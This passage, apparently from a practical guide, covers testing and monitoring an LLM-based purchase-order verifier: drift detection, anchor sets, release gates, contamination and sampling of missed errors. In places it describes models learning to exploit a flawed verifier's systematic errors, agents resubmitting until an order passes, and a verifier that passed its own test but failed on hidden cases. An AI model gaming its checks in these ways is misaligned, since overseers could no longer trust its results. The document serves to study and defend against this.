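| The exact text that the verifier received | New forms, missing pages or altered evidence |
| The model requested, the model identifier returned, the provider and the time | A different model |
| The version of the prompt and of each control | An edited prompt or a new control |
| The temperature, the number of runs and the rule for combining them | A different way of reaching the verdict |
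| The versions of the programs that extract documents and read replies | A fault outside the model |
| The raw reply, the recorded verdict, the control named and any error | Crashes or unreadable replies that look like verdicts |

The model identifier may be missing or uninformative. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers rarely disclose versions or the details of updates. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the provider may change the model, or the software and hardware that run it, even when a customer selects a fixed version.

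Customers can check for such changes themselves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts whose outputs are very sensitive to small changes in the model and resends them at intervals. It needs only the model's output and costs about one-thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of that kind. This check can show that the model has changed, but the company still has to find out whether the model now misses more gaps.

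Saving the raw replies matters because the program that reads them can record an error as a verdict. Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and measured accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their program counted some unreadable replies as votes for the first answer and didn't save the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debates.

The testing software needs a version number too. At Meta, Fu and colleagues found that the meaning of an overall score had changed between versions of their evaluation program, although the separate measurements had stayed stable. Their system now rejects comparisons of results from different versions unless the difference between versions is what they want to test.

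It also helps to make one change at a time. If the company edits the prompt and switches models on the same day, it won't be able to tell from the records which change caused the extra flags.

### Run both months' orders through both versions

If the old verifier is still available, the company can give both versions the same saved orders. Suppose these are the shares that each version flags:

| | Old version | Current version |
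|---|---|---|
| Last month's orders | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| This month's orders | 7.9% | 8.0% |

The two versions flag almost the same share of each month's orders, so the rise comes from the orders or the evidence in their files. If the current version had flagged 8% of both months' orders and the old version 5.3%, the rise would come from the verifier. If nearly all the extra flags are for the thirteenth control, the company can identify the cause without rerunning anything.

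A provider may withdraw the old model, though. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) sent the same 12 school essays to 12 models for grading at three points in the study. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, failed on all 12 essays because the provider had restricted access to it partway through. When this happens, the company can still compare the two versions on any cases for which it saved the old verdicts.

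### Fixed cases with frozen human labels

An anchor set is a fixed group of cases with human labels that never change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses one to decide whether a fall in an AI product's scores comes from the product or from the model that judges it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose 200 cases with human labels and keep them out of all other testing and adjustment.
2. Have the judge score them, and record the average difference between its scores and the human labels.
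3. After every five new items, have the current judge score one randomly chosen anchor, and watch for a change in that average difference.
4. Separately, watch the judge's scores on new items for a fall in quality.

The anchors are old, fixed cases, so a worse product can't alter their scores, and a real change in those scores must come from the judge. The method detects only changes from the judge's original behaviour, so it won't flag a judge that was always too strict.

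A change in the judge may affect the scores on new items before there are enough anchors to reveal it. Li therefore waits for a set number of items, called the guard window, before attributing a change in scores to the product.

| Alarm on new items | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | Before it, or within the guard window after it | The judge changed |
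| Yes | None by the end of the guard window | The product changed |

Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, with any change introduced at item 300, and Li repeated each test 60 times with different random draws.

| What happened | Correct result, chatbot answers | Correct result, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Li replaced the judge with another model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
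| Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, with a guard window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| The same stricter prompt, with a window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| The product became worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing changed | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

All 60 correct results in the first row involve the same switch, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they don't show that the method would detect 60 different updates. The new judge was also more lenient, and the monitor for new items reacts only to falling scores, so the method was very unlikely to attribute the change to the product.

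The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the scores on new items too. In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse, and Li still counts "the judge changed" as correct. So an alarm on the anchors doesn't show that the decisions are sound. After such an alarm, the purchasing company would have to repair its verifier and then recheck the recent orders.

The method is much less reliable with fewer anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it detected the new model in four of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li lowered the judge's scores on chatbot answers, this smaller set-up wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm on new items came long before the one on the anchors. Even with 200 anchors, detecting the new model took a median of 498 items on the chatbot answers, or about 100 anchor checks.

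The purchasing company should save its anchors as original documents and send them through the same extraction software as live orders. If it saves only the extracted text, a fault in that software will affect the live orders but not the anchors, and the company will wrongly conclude that the buyers' decisions have changed.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if testers run it once, on an amount of data they chose in advance. The risk grows if they repeat the test every week and stop at the first significant result. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

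Li tried a common version of this practice, a rolling z-test, which compares the average of the most recent results with the original average. Li reran the test after every anchor. It raised false alarms on 75% of the chatbot-answer streams and 67% of the summary streams in which the judge had not changed. In the chatbot-answer streams where the judge did change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

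A stricter threshold can control false alarms, but it may hide real changes. Li set the threshold for another standard method, the Page–Hinkley test, using 60 extra streams in which nothing changed. The test then raised false alarms on 8% of unchanged chatbot streams and detected the new model in only 8% of streams where the model changed. Li's own method raised false alarms on 3% and detected the new model in 97%. The 97% is lower than the 60 of 60 above, apparently because this comparison excludes alarms that came before the change.

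### A running score that testers can check at any time

Li's method uses e-values, which measure evidence against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, an e-value averages at most 1. Testers can multiply the e-values from successive cases into a running score and check it after every case without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

Suppose that the purchase verifier normally misses at most 5% of the planted gaps in its anchor set, and the company wants to know if this rises to 20%. The score starts at 1. For each result, the testers multiply it by the probability of that result at a miss rate of 20%, divided by its probability at 5%:

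- Miss: 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4
- Catch: 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.842

They raise an alarm when the score reaches 20.

| Planted gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Catch | Catch | Miss | Catch | Catch | Miss | Catch | Catch | Miss |
| Score | 0.84 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 22.8 |

Three misses within the first nine gaps are enough, in any order, because 4³ × 0.842⁶ = 22.8. If the third miss comes at the tenth gap, the score reaches only 19.2.

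If the true miss rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however long the testers continue.

The testers must draw each anchor at random and then return it to the set. A verifier tends to miss the same gaps each time, so its results on a fixed sequence of cases wouldn't be independent. With random draws, if an unchanged verifier misses four of 100 gap anchors, every draw has a 4% chance of a miss.

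The test's starting rate has to match the verifier's own miss rate. In the example report, version 2.3 missed 11% of gaps, so a test that assumes 5% would probably raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. The company could instead test 11% against 25%, multiplying by 2.27 for each miss and 0.84 for each catch.

If the miss rate rose from 5% to only 10%, the score in the example would tend to fall, and the alarm might never sound. Testing 5% against 10% would suit that smaller change better. The multipliers would be 2 and 0.947, and the test would need more anchors.

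A long run of good results also makes this simple score slow to react. After 60 gaps with three misses, the score has fallen to about 0.004. If the miss rate then jumps to 20%, the alarm will take more than 60 further gaps on average, compared with about 25 from a fresh start. The company can reset the score to 1 every quarter, but each reset adds another 5% risk of a false alarm. To keep the total risk at 5% over four quarters, it would need an alarm level of 80.

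### A newer model may be a worse verifier

All five model changes that Sunkavalli studied made essay grading stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A school that changed models between two years could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing. Having both models score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100. A purchase verifier that only passes or flags an order gives less information per case than one that gives a score out of 1,000, so the company would probably need more cases.

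Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. They compared old and new versions from three model families on proposals for machine-learning research. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- **All scores shift, but the order stays the same.** Testers can adjust the scores. Qwen 3.6 came closest to this, with scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5's.
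- **The judge ranks the cases differently.** No adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order, so testers have to score the cases again.
- **The judge stops distinguishing between cases.** Testers shouldn't use it. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score.

The Mistral model still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal, so someone skimming its explanations might not have noticed the problem. After the upgrade, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different.

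Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new judge with about 200 calls before it scores anything important. Their study also shows a risk in relying on anchors alone. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors, which included specially chosen clean and flawed proposals. On ordinary proposals, the difference was only 0.11, which could have been chance. The purchasing company should therefore also compare the two versions on some ordinary orders.

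A larger or newer model won't necessarily give more accurate verdicts either. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between models adjacent in size or release, drawn from two families. After allowing for the number of tests, they found a reliable gain in only two, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. They found none in the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases, though small differences may have gone undetected. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%), and no judge came first on all four datasets.

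Two versions can also have the same detection rate but miss different gaps, even when the company gives both the same 100 orders with planted gaps.

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches it** | 84 | 6 |
| **Old version misses it** | 6 | 4 |

Both versions detect 90% of the gaps, but the new one misses six that the old one caught. If all six involve split orders, the upgrade has weakened that control. The company should therefore examine each order whose verdict changed.

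### When the verifier stays the same but the orders change

A verifier can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. If the company starts buying cloud services, the verifier may have to interpret subscriptions and usage charges that never appeared in its tests. Its accuracy on an anchor set of office equipment purchases would stay the same.

Netflix checks for this with new human labels. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a judge that checks short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, at least three people label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. The majority label serves as the correct answer. The researchers then score the judge and each person against it, and require:

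Judge's score ≥ average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

Suppose three people score 90%, 92% and 94%. Their average is 92% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, so the judge must score at least 88%, which is two standard deviations below the average. In a harder week, they score 78%, 84% and 90%, and the minimum falls to 72%. The minimum therefore allows for cases that people also find difficult. However, three people give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a week of careless labelling would lower the minimum too. The purchasing company should therefore add a fixed minimum.

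The researchers apply the same rule separately to new titles. If the judge falls below the limit, an automatic process revises the judge's instructions, and a person reviews the new version before it goes live. The researchers keep the old instructions so they can restore them if needed. The judge never fell below the limit during a five-week trial, so the trial didn't test this process.

The weekly reviews also turned up problems that didn't show in the scores, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. The company's reviewers should likewise write down why an order worries them, even when they agree with the verifier's verdict.

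Revising the prompt can help after the cases change, but it may not fully restore performance. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, had two judge models rate 500 turns from online-shopping conversations and abruptly changed the mix of cases after the 214th turn. They tested six methods of repeatedly revising each model's prompt using human ratings, and compared the results with those from an unrevised prompt.

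All 12 lost some of their advantage immediately after the change. By the end, all 12 again had lower errors than the unrevised prompt, but for most the advantage was smaller than before the change. In one series of tests, a GPT judge's error was 58% lower than the unrevised prompt's before the change, 12% higher immediately afterwards and 25% lower at the end. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the revisions may have fitted the earlier cases too closely, but they didn't prove this.

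The study also compared revisions on a fixed schedule with revisions triggered by recent errors. It tested four trigger settings for each of two methods, and seven of the eight combinations matched or improved on the fixed schedule. The most responsive setting did best but required more frequent revisions. The study assumed that a correct human rating was available immediately after every turn. A purchasing company may not learn about a missed gap until months later, so it would react more slowly.

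### A testing schedule for the purchase verifier

Suppose the company has 200 anchors, 100 with a gap and 100 clean, and the verifier gives the wrong verdict on at most 5% of each group.

| When | What runs | What the testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the model, prompt, controls or software | The three harness checks, the basic pair of cases for each control, then all 960 test cases through both versions | Missed limits and changed verdicts |
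| Every day | Ten gap anchors and ten clean anchors, drawn at random | A running score of 40 for misses or false alarms, a new model identifier, or more crashes and abstentions |
| Every week | All 200 anchors, and a sample of new orders that at least three people label | A weak control, or worse results than the human reviewers |
| After an incident | The saved order, several times through the version used then and the current one | Whether the fault is old, new or intermittent |
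| Every quarter | A review of the anchors and their labels | Outdated rules, forms or types of purchase |

The daily alarm level is 40 because there are two running scores, each with a one in 40 chance of a false alarm, which keeps the combined risk to at most 5% until the next reset. If the miss rate rose to 20%, ten gap anchors a day would be enough to detect it in about three days on average. At ten cents a run, the daily check costs two dollars, and running all 960 cases through both versions costs 192 dollars.

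When a daily alarm sounds, the testers should compare the records from before and after the change and send new orders to human reviewers until they find the cause. After an incident, they also add the order involved to the test suite. They use the weekly sample to estimate how many gaps the verifier misses in live orders.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends running a fixed set of cases automatically after any change to the model, the prompt or the document collection. This works for changes the company makes or hears about, and the daily anchors are meant to catch the rest.

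#### What blocks a release

The company should block a new version if any of these is true:

- It fails any of the limits from the example report on the controls that it decides.
- It gives the wrong verdict on either basic case for a control.
- It misses a gap that the old version caught on a high-loss control, and nobody has investigated the difference.
- The harness can't distinguish a pass, a flag and a failed run.
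- A control has changed, and nobody has checked the affected labels in the answer key.

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a release check of this kind stopped a version that didn't cite its evidence properly. The company still has to choose its pass marks carefully. *Test Before You Deploy* acknowledges that its pass marks were intuitive and had no statistical basis. The company can set better ones using its estimated losses and the ranges around its measured rates.

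The release check should be tested too. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a deliberate prompt change that removed important safety rules from two support-ticket systems. Their scores for following policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the release check rejected both. It also rejected them after a subtler change that lowered the scores by only eight and two points. The purchasing company could add an instruction to accept one approval for any amount, then confirm that the check blocks that version.

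If a release goes wrong, the company can restore an old prompt, but it may not be able to restore a model that the provider has withdrawn. The company should have enough reviewers available to check the most important orders by hand while it tests a replacement.

#### When to renew the anchor set

Frozen labels are useful only while they are correct. If the company raises the approval limit to 15,000, for example, the testers should correct the labels of the affected anchors, record the date and reset the running scores.

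The testers should also add anchors when the company introduces new forms or starts buying different things. If developers have used any anchors to improve the prompt, the testers should move those to the ordinary test suite and replace them.

Replacing the whole set at once would break the comparison with earlier results. Running the old and new sets together for a few weeks on the same version of the verifier is safer, because testers can learn its normal results on the new cases. If results on both sets change suddenly, the verifier has probably changed. If results on the two sets differ from the start but stay stable, one set is harder.

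## Will a good test result hold in real use?

The release check and the daily anchors use cases that the testers chose, and a good result on those cases may not carry over to next month's orders. Live orders may differ from the test cases, developers may have tuned the verifier on the suite, the verifier's model may have seen the suite in training, or the people and agents who write the orders may have learned what passes.

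### Live orders contain things that test orders lack

Test orders are usually tidy and arrive alone, but a live order may come with a colleague's query or a warning from another program. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) measured how an AI auditor reacts to such warnings when it reviews the work of a chain of AI agents. The auditor claimed a defect in 0.0% of 7,996 defect-free episodes where no agent had raised a concern. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor claimed a defect in 34.6% of the defect-free episodes from GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 74.7% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. It claimed a defect in only 40.4% of the Claude episodes that had one.

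This auditor would have a false alarm rate of zero on a test suite of orders without comments. Suppose that 10% of the company's clean orders carry a mistaken query from a colleague, and that the purchase verifier wrongly flags 34.6% of those and no other clean orders. Its false alarm rate in use would be about 3.5%.

The number of documents per request can also matter. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found planted errors reasonably well when given one to ten documents at a time, but its performance collapsed at 48. The model had to fetch the documents from web addresses, so it may have failed to retrieve some. Either way, a test with one document per request wouldn't have revealed the problem.

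Live cases may also be harder. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how 15 language models judged answers without a reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models wrongly rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. The models tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they often rejected a right answer because their own was wrong.

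The testers can look for such differences by comparing a few dozen live files with the test files for length, number of documents and the comments in them. They can then rerun existing test cases as they would appear in live use, with the same batch size and the same kinds of comment. They can also add cases from a new source. If the whole suite comes from office purchases, they can build the next 50 pairs from warehouse orders, which use different suppliers and forms. A clear fall in the detection rate would suggest that the verifier relies on something particular to office orders.

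### Developers have tuned the verifier on the suite

Developers who adjust the verifier until it passes a case may, as with the split order for monitors, have fixed only that case.

Choosing the version with the best test score can inflate that score, even if nobody studies the cases. Suppose developers try ten prompts on the same 100 gap cases, and each prompt's true detection rate is 85%. If the ten results vary independently, the best will score about 90% on average, by luck. Results on the same cases are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

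Hidden cases, which the developers never see, reveal both problems. Yin and colleagues kept all their test cases from the agents that wrote the verifiers. In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a verifier for cancelling a booking. The verifier required the raw text of each request to be in a particular data format, although the task did not. The agent's own test supplied requests that had already been parsed, so it never tested that requirement. On the hidden cases, the verifier rejected all seven valid solutions.

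Someone other than the developers should write the company's hidden cases, starting from the text of the controls. The developers can see the detection and false alarm rates for each control, but not which orders failed. Even the rates reveal something about the hidden cases if developers ask for them after every small change, so it makes sense to run the hidden set only on versions that are ready for release and to log each use. Once a developer has used a hidden case, it moves to the ordinary suite, as an anchor does.

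### The model may have seen the suite in training

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include published tests and their answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%.

Familiarity of this kind may distort results badly. In another study in the survey, researchers trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and memorisation is only one possible explanation. These models were solving problems rather than checking them, but a verifier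 that remembers the answer to a test case has a similar advantage.

The company's private orders are unlikely to be in a model's training data unless someone has published them or the provider trains on its customers' requests. Cases borrowed from a public benchmark are more likely to be there. To check, testers can give the model the start of each case and see whether it completes the rest word for word, although a model may have learned from a case it can't reproduce.

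A stronger test is to write new cases after the model's training cut-off date, with the same controls, conditions and difficulty as the old ones, and compare the results. If the verifier detects 95 of 100 old gaps and 85 of 100 new ones, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 2 to 18. In that case, the old results probably overstate how well the verifier detects gaps, though the testers should check that the new cases aren't harder.

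### Stronger decision-makers make mistakes that are harder to see

A verifier's detection rate depends partly on the source of the mistakes. In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to mathematics problems without a reference answer. It detected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

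Neither answering model had trained against this verifier, so the fall doesn't show that a model learned to deceive it. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the finished answer looked sound. When the answers came from strong models, filtering them with GPT-4o, the better verifier, improved accuracy little more than filtering them with a model of seven billion parameters.

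A fall like this can cancel the benefit of a better decision-maker. Suppose the weaker model gets 50% of its answers wrong and the stronger one 20%. At those detection rates, 16% of the weaker model's answers would be wrong but accepted by the verifier, compared with 17% of the stronger model's. If the company upgrades the agent that drafts its purchase orders, the testers should therefore retest the verifier on gaps that the new agent produces.

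### Why the pattern of errors matters more than the rate

The risk is greater when a system trains against the verifier. In the kind of training Gupta and Joshi survey, a model writes several answers to a question, the verifier rewards those it accepts, and the model becomes more likely to produce the better-rewarded answers.

Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and, at random, 10% of wrong ones. Right answers still get a much higher average reward, so the model learns in the right direction, only more slowly. The 85-point difference between the two acceptance rates is Youden's index again, and in theory the speed of learning scales with it. Now suppose that 1% of the wrong answers share some feature and the verifier accepts every one of them. The detection rate only falls from 90% to 89.1%, but answers with that feature now get a higher average reward than right answers do,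 so a model that produces them will learn to produce more.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems, where they could always calculate the true answer. They trained small models against a perfect verifier and against versions with added errors. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematically rejecting right answers also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to write their answers in a form the verifier accepted. Systematically accepting wrong answers was much more harmful. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% when the verifier systematically accepted one kind of wrong answer, and 0.6% when it accepted another.

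The outcome depended largely on how often the model already produced the rewarded feature and whether answers with that feature tended to be better or worse than average. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. For example, one faulty verifier accepted answers within a margin on either side of the correct one. When the researchers removed half of that margin, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up worse.

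The survey's conclusion has limits. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers randomly reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, so random errors aren't always mild. Systematic errors don't always spread either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied wrong acceptances that occur naturally in a set of programming tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors raised the training score by 8.4 points and accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2, but they didn't grow over 800 training steps. Of the survey's 46 studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and none trains an agent on long tasks like purchasing.

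The purchasing company can have the same problem without training anything. Suppose its orders contain 1,000 gaps a year and the verifier misses 5% of them. If the misses are random, requesters can't learn anything from them. But if all 50 are of one kind that the verifier never catches, requesters will notice that such orders go through and may repeat them without meaning to cheat. If half of the other 950 gaps gradually take that form, the verifier will miss 525 gaps a year, while its results on the anchor set stay the same.

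Random misses become a problem if an agent can revise and resubmit an order until it passes. If the verifier has an independent 10% chance of missing a gap on each attempt, an order that still has the gap has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts. The company should record every attempt and have a person review orders that pass after several rejections.

The weekly sample of labelled orders can reveal adaptation, as long as it includes orders that the verifier passed. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's detection and false alarm rates on the output of the system being trained, at the start and end of training. They cite a case in which a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training.

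Occasionally using a more reliable check can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one at every tenth step, models that would have stalled mostly recovered. To prevent a collapse, they had to use the perfect verifier at every second step, and in most cases the models kept the behaviour that the faulty verifier rewarded.

### Reviewers who see only flags never count a missed gap

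In many companies, people review only the decisions that a verifier flags. They discover false alarms quickly, because a reviewer opens the file and finds nothing wrong. When the verifier misses a gap, nobody reviews the decision, so the miss doesn't appear in the statistics.

Suppose the verifier flags 200 of 10,000 orders and reviewers confirm a gap in 120 of those 200, so its precision is 60%. Its detection rate is 100% if none of the other 9,800 orders has a gap, but 20% if 480 of them do. The reviewers would see the same 200 flags in both cases.

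A verifier that becomes more lenient can appear to improve. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three openly available models as judges of solutions to mathematics problems. Before some judgments, the model was shown an earlier exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. In one set of tests, this cut Qwen3.6-35B's false alarm rate from 23.2% to about 19.7% and its detection rate from 90.1% to 88.5%. If 2% of 10,000 orders had gaps, those changes would raise precision from 7.3% to 8.4% and missed gaps from 20 to 23, but reviewers would notice only the better precision.

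The change was probably worthwhile in that experiment, since false alarms fell by more than detection did. But nobody had asked the models to become more lenient, and one model the researchers had excluded from their main analysis became stricter.

### Estimating the misses from 500 unflagged orders

The company can fix this by checking a random sample of the orders that the verifier passed. Lawyers use the same method when they search large collections of documents for a court case, and they call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the general approach of sampling both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents. The company already reviews every flag, so it needs to sample only from the other 9,800 orders.

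Suppose reviewers check 500 of them and find three gaps.

1. The share with a gap is 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%.
2. Applied to all 9,800 orders, that is about 59 missed gaps.
3. The detection rate is 120 ÷ (120 + 59) = 67%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three gaps. The exact 95% interval for the share runs from 0.12% to 1.74%. If the true share were 0.12%, a sample of 500 would contain three or more gaps only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.74%, the sample would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

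| | Share of passed orders with a gap | Missed gaps | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.12% | 12 | 91% |
| Estimate | 0.6% | 59 | 67% |
| Upper end | 1.74% | 171 | 41% |

The reviewers can't tell from this sample whether the verifier is good or misses more than half of all gaps. If they checked 2,000 orders and found 12 gaps, the estimated detection rate would still be 67%, but the range would narrow to between 54% and 80%. Even if they checked 500 orders and found no gaps, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detection rate was at least about 67%.

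Legal teams have sometimes relied on a standard sample size instead of working out this range. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is wide for 9,800 orders, because two percentage points is 196 orders, more than all the gaps the reviewers confirmed. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to quoting such margins when the speaker means "a random sample of size 2,400". The company should report the number of orders checked, the number of gaps found and the range for the detection rate.

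If there is time to check only some of the flags as well, a small first sample can show where further checks are most useful. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked 350 labels that a Qwen model had given to LinkedIn records and found 62 misses and eight false alarms. From these it estimated that there were 22 misses for each false alarm overall, so the next round of checks went to the unflagged records. After a rule about location was added, the estimate fell to 2.7 misses for each false alarm, and the next round was divided between flagged and unflagged records.

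### Planted cases and the airport precedent

Random samples contain few gaps, so they provide little evidence about any single control. The company can learn more by planting orders with known gaps among the live ones. Planted orders pass through the same queue, extraction software and human review as live orders, whereas testers run anchors separately.

Airports have long done this with people. Real bombs and guns are so rare in cabin baggage that security officers get almost no practice or feedback. Threat image projection, which many countries require, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it. Under European rules, officers at many airports whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

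*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines the system at one European airport, where officers caught 88% of the projected threats. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate how realistic 600 of the images were, and each image received at least 12 ratings. By these ratings, 34% of the images were unrealistic, for reasons such as the threat being in an impossible position or in a place where no attacker would hide it. The share was 8% when the system projected the threat into a bag and 65% when it projected it onto loose items in a tray.

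Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the measured rate probably overstates how well officers detect real threats. For instance, if officers caught 98% of the unrealistic images, they would have caught about 83% of the realistic ones. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

#### Real actions triggered by false orders

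A projected gun exists only on a screen, but a planted purchase order could have real consequences. The company may buy 20 monitors that nobody wants if the verifier misses the gap, or somebody may open an inquiry into Dana if the verifier catches it.

The company therefore needs a list of planted orders that neither the verifier nor the reviewers can see. The ordering system should check that list just before it sends anything to a supplier and block any order on it. The testers should try this block on a harmless order first. The finance team should remove planted orders from budgets and spending reports. Staff whose names appear on planted orders should agree beforehand, and a named manager should be able to reveal that an order was planted before anyone is accused.

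#### Recognition of the planted cases

If officers learn to look for badly projected images, they may pay less attention to the real contents of the bag. A language model might likewise react to traces of editing, as Claude did to the odd decimals in Panda's accounts. Airports can reduce the problem by preparing complete images in advance and checking each one, although this works only where officers can't see the actual bag. This is easier for the company, which can prepare whole orders and send them through its normal forms.

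The result on planted gaps can be compared with the random sample. If the verifier catches 90% of the planted gaps but the random sample of 500 gives an estimate of 67%, the planted orders may be too easy. The range around that estimate extends to 91%, so the company would need to check more passed orders to find out.

#### Reviewer fatigue

Each planted gap the verifier catches gives a reviewer another file to read. At a 90% detection rate, 100 planted orders a month would add 90 flags to the usual 200, while 20 would add 18. Twenty a month over a year is still enough to estimate a 90% rate to within about four percentage points.

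Some planted cases may help reviewers, though. People miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Airports insert images of fake threats into X-ray scans of bags partly to counter this. The reviewers who check 500 passed orders and find only three gaps face the same difficulty.

The testers could add 20 orders with planted gaps to that sample after the verifier has processed it, so that no planted order reaches a supplier. If the reviewers find 16 of the 20, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real gaps too. The estimated number of gaps the verifier missed then rises from 59 to about 74, and its estimated detection rate falls from 67% to 62%, assuming that the reviewers judged all 200 flagged orders correctly. Twenty planted orders allow only a rough correction, but without them the company would have to assume that its reviewers found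 every gap.
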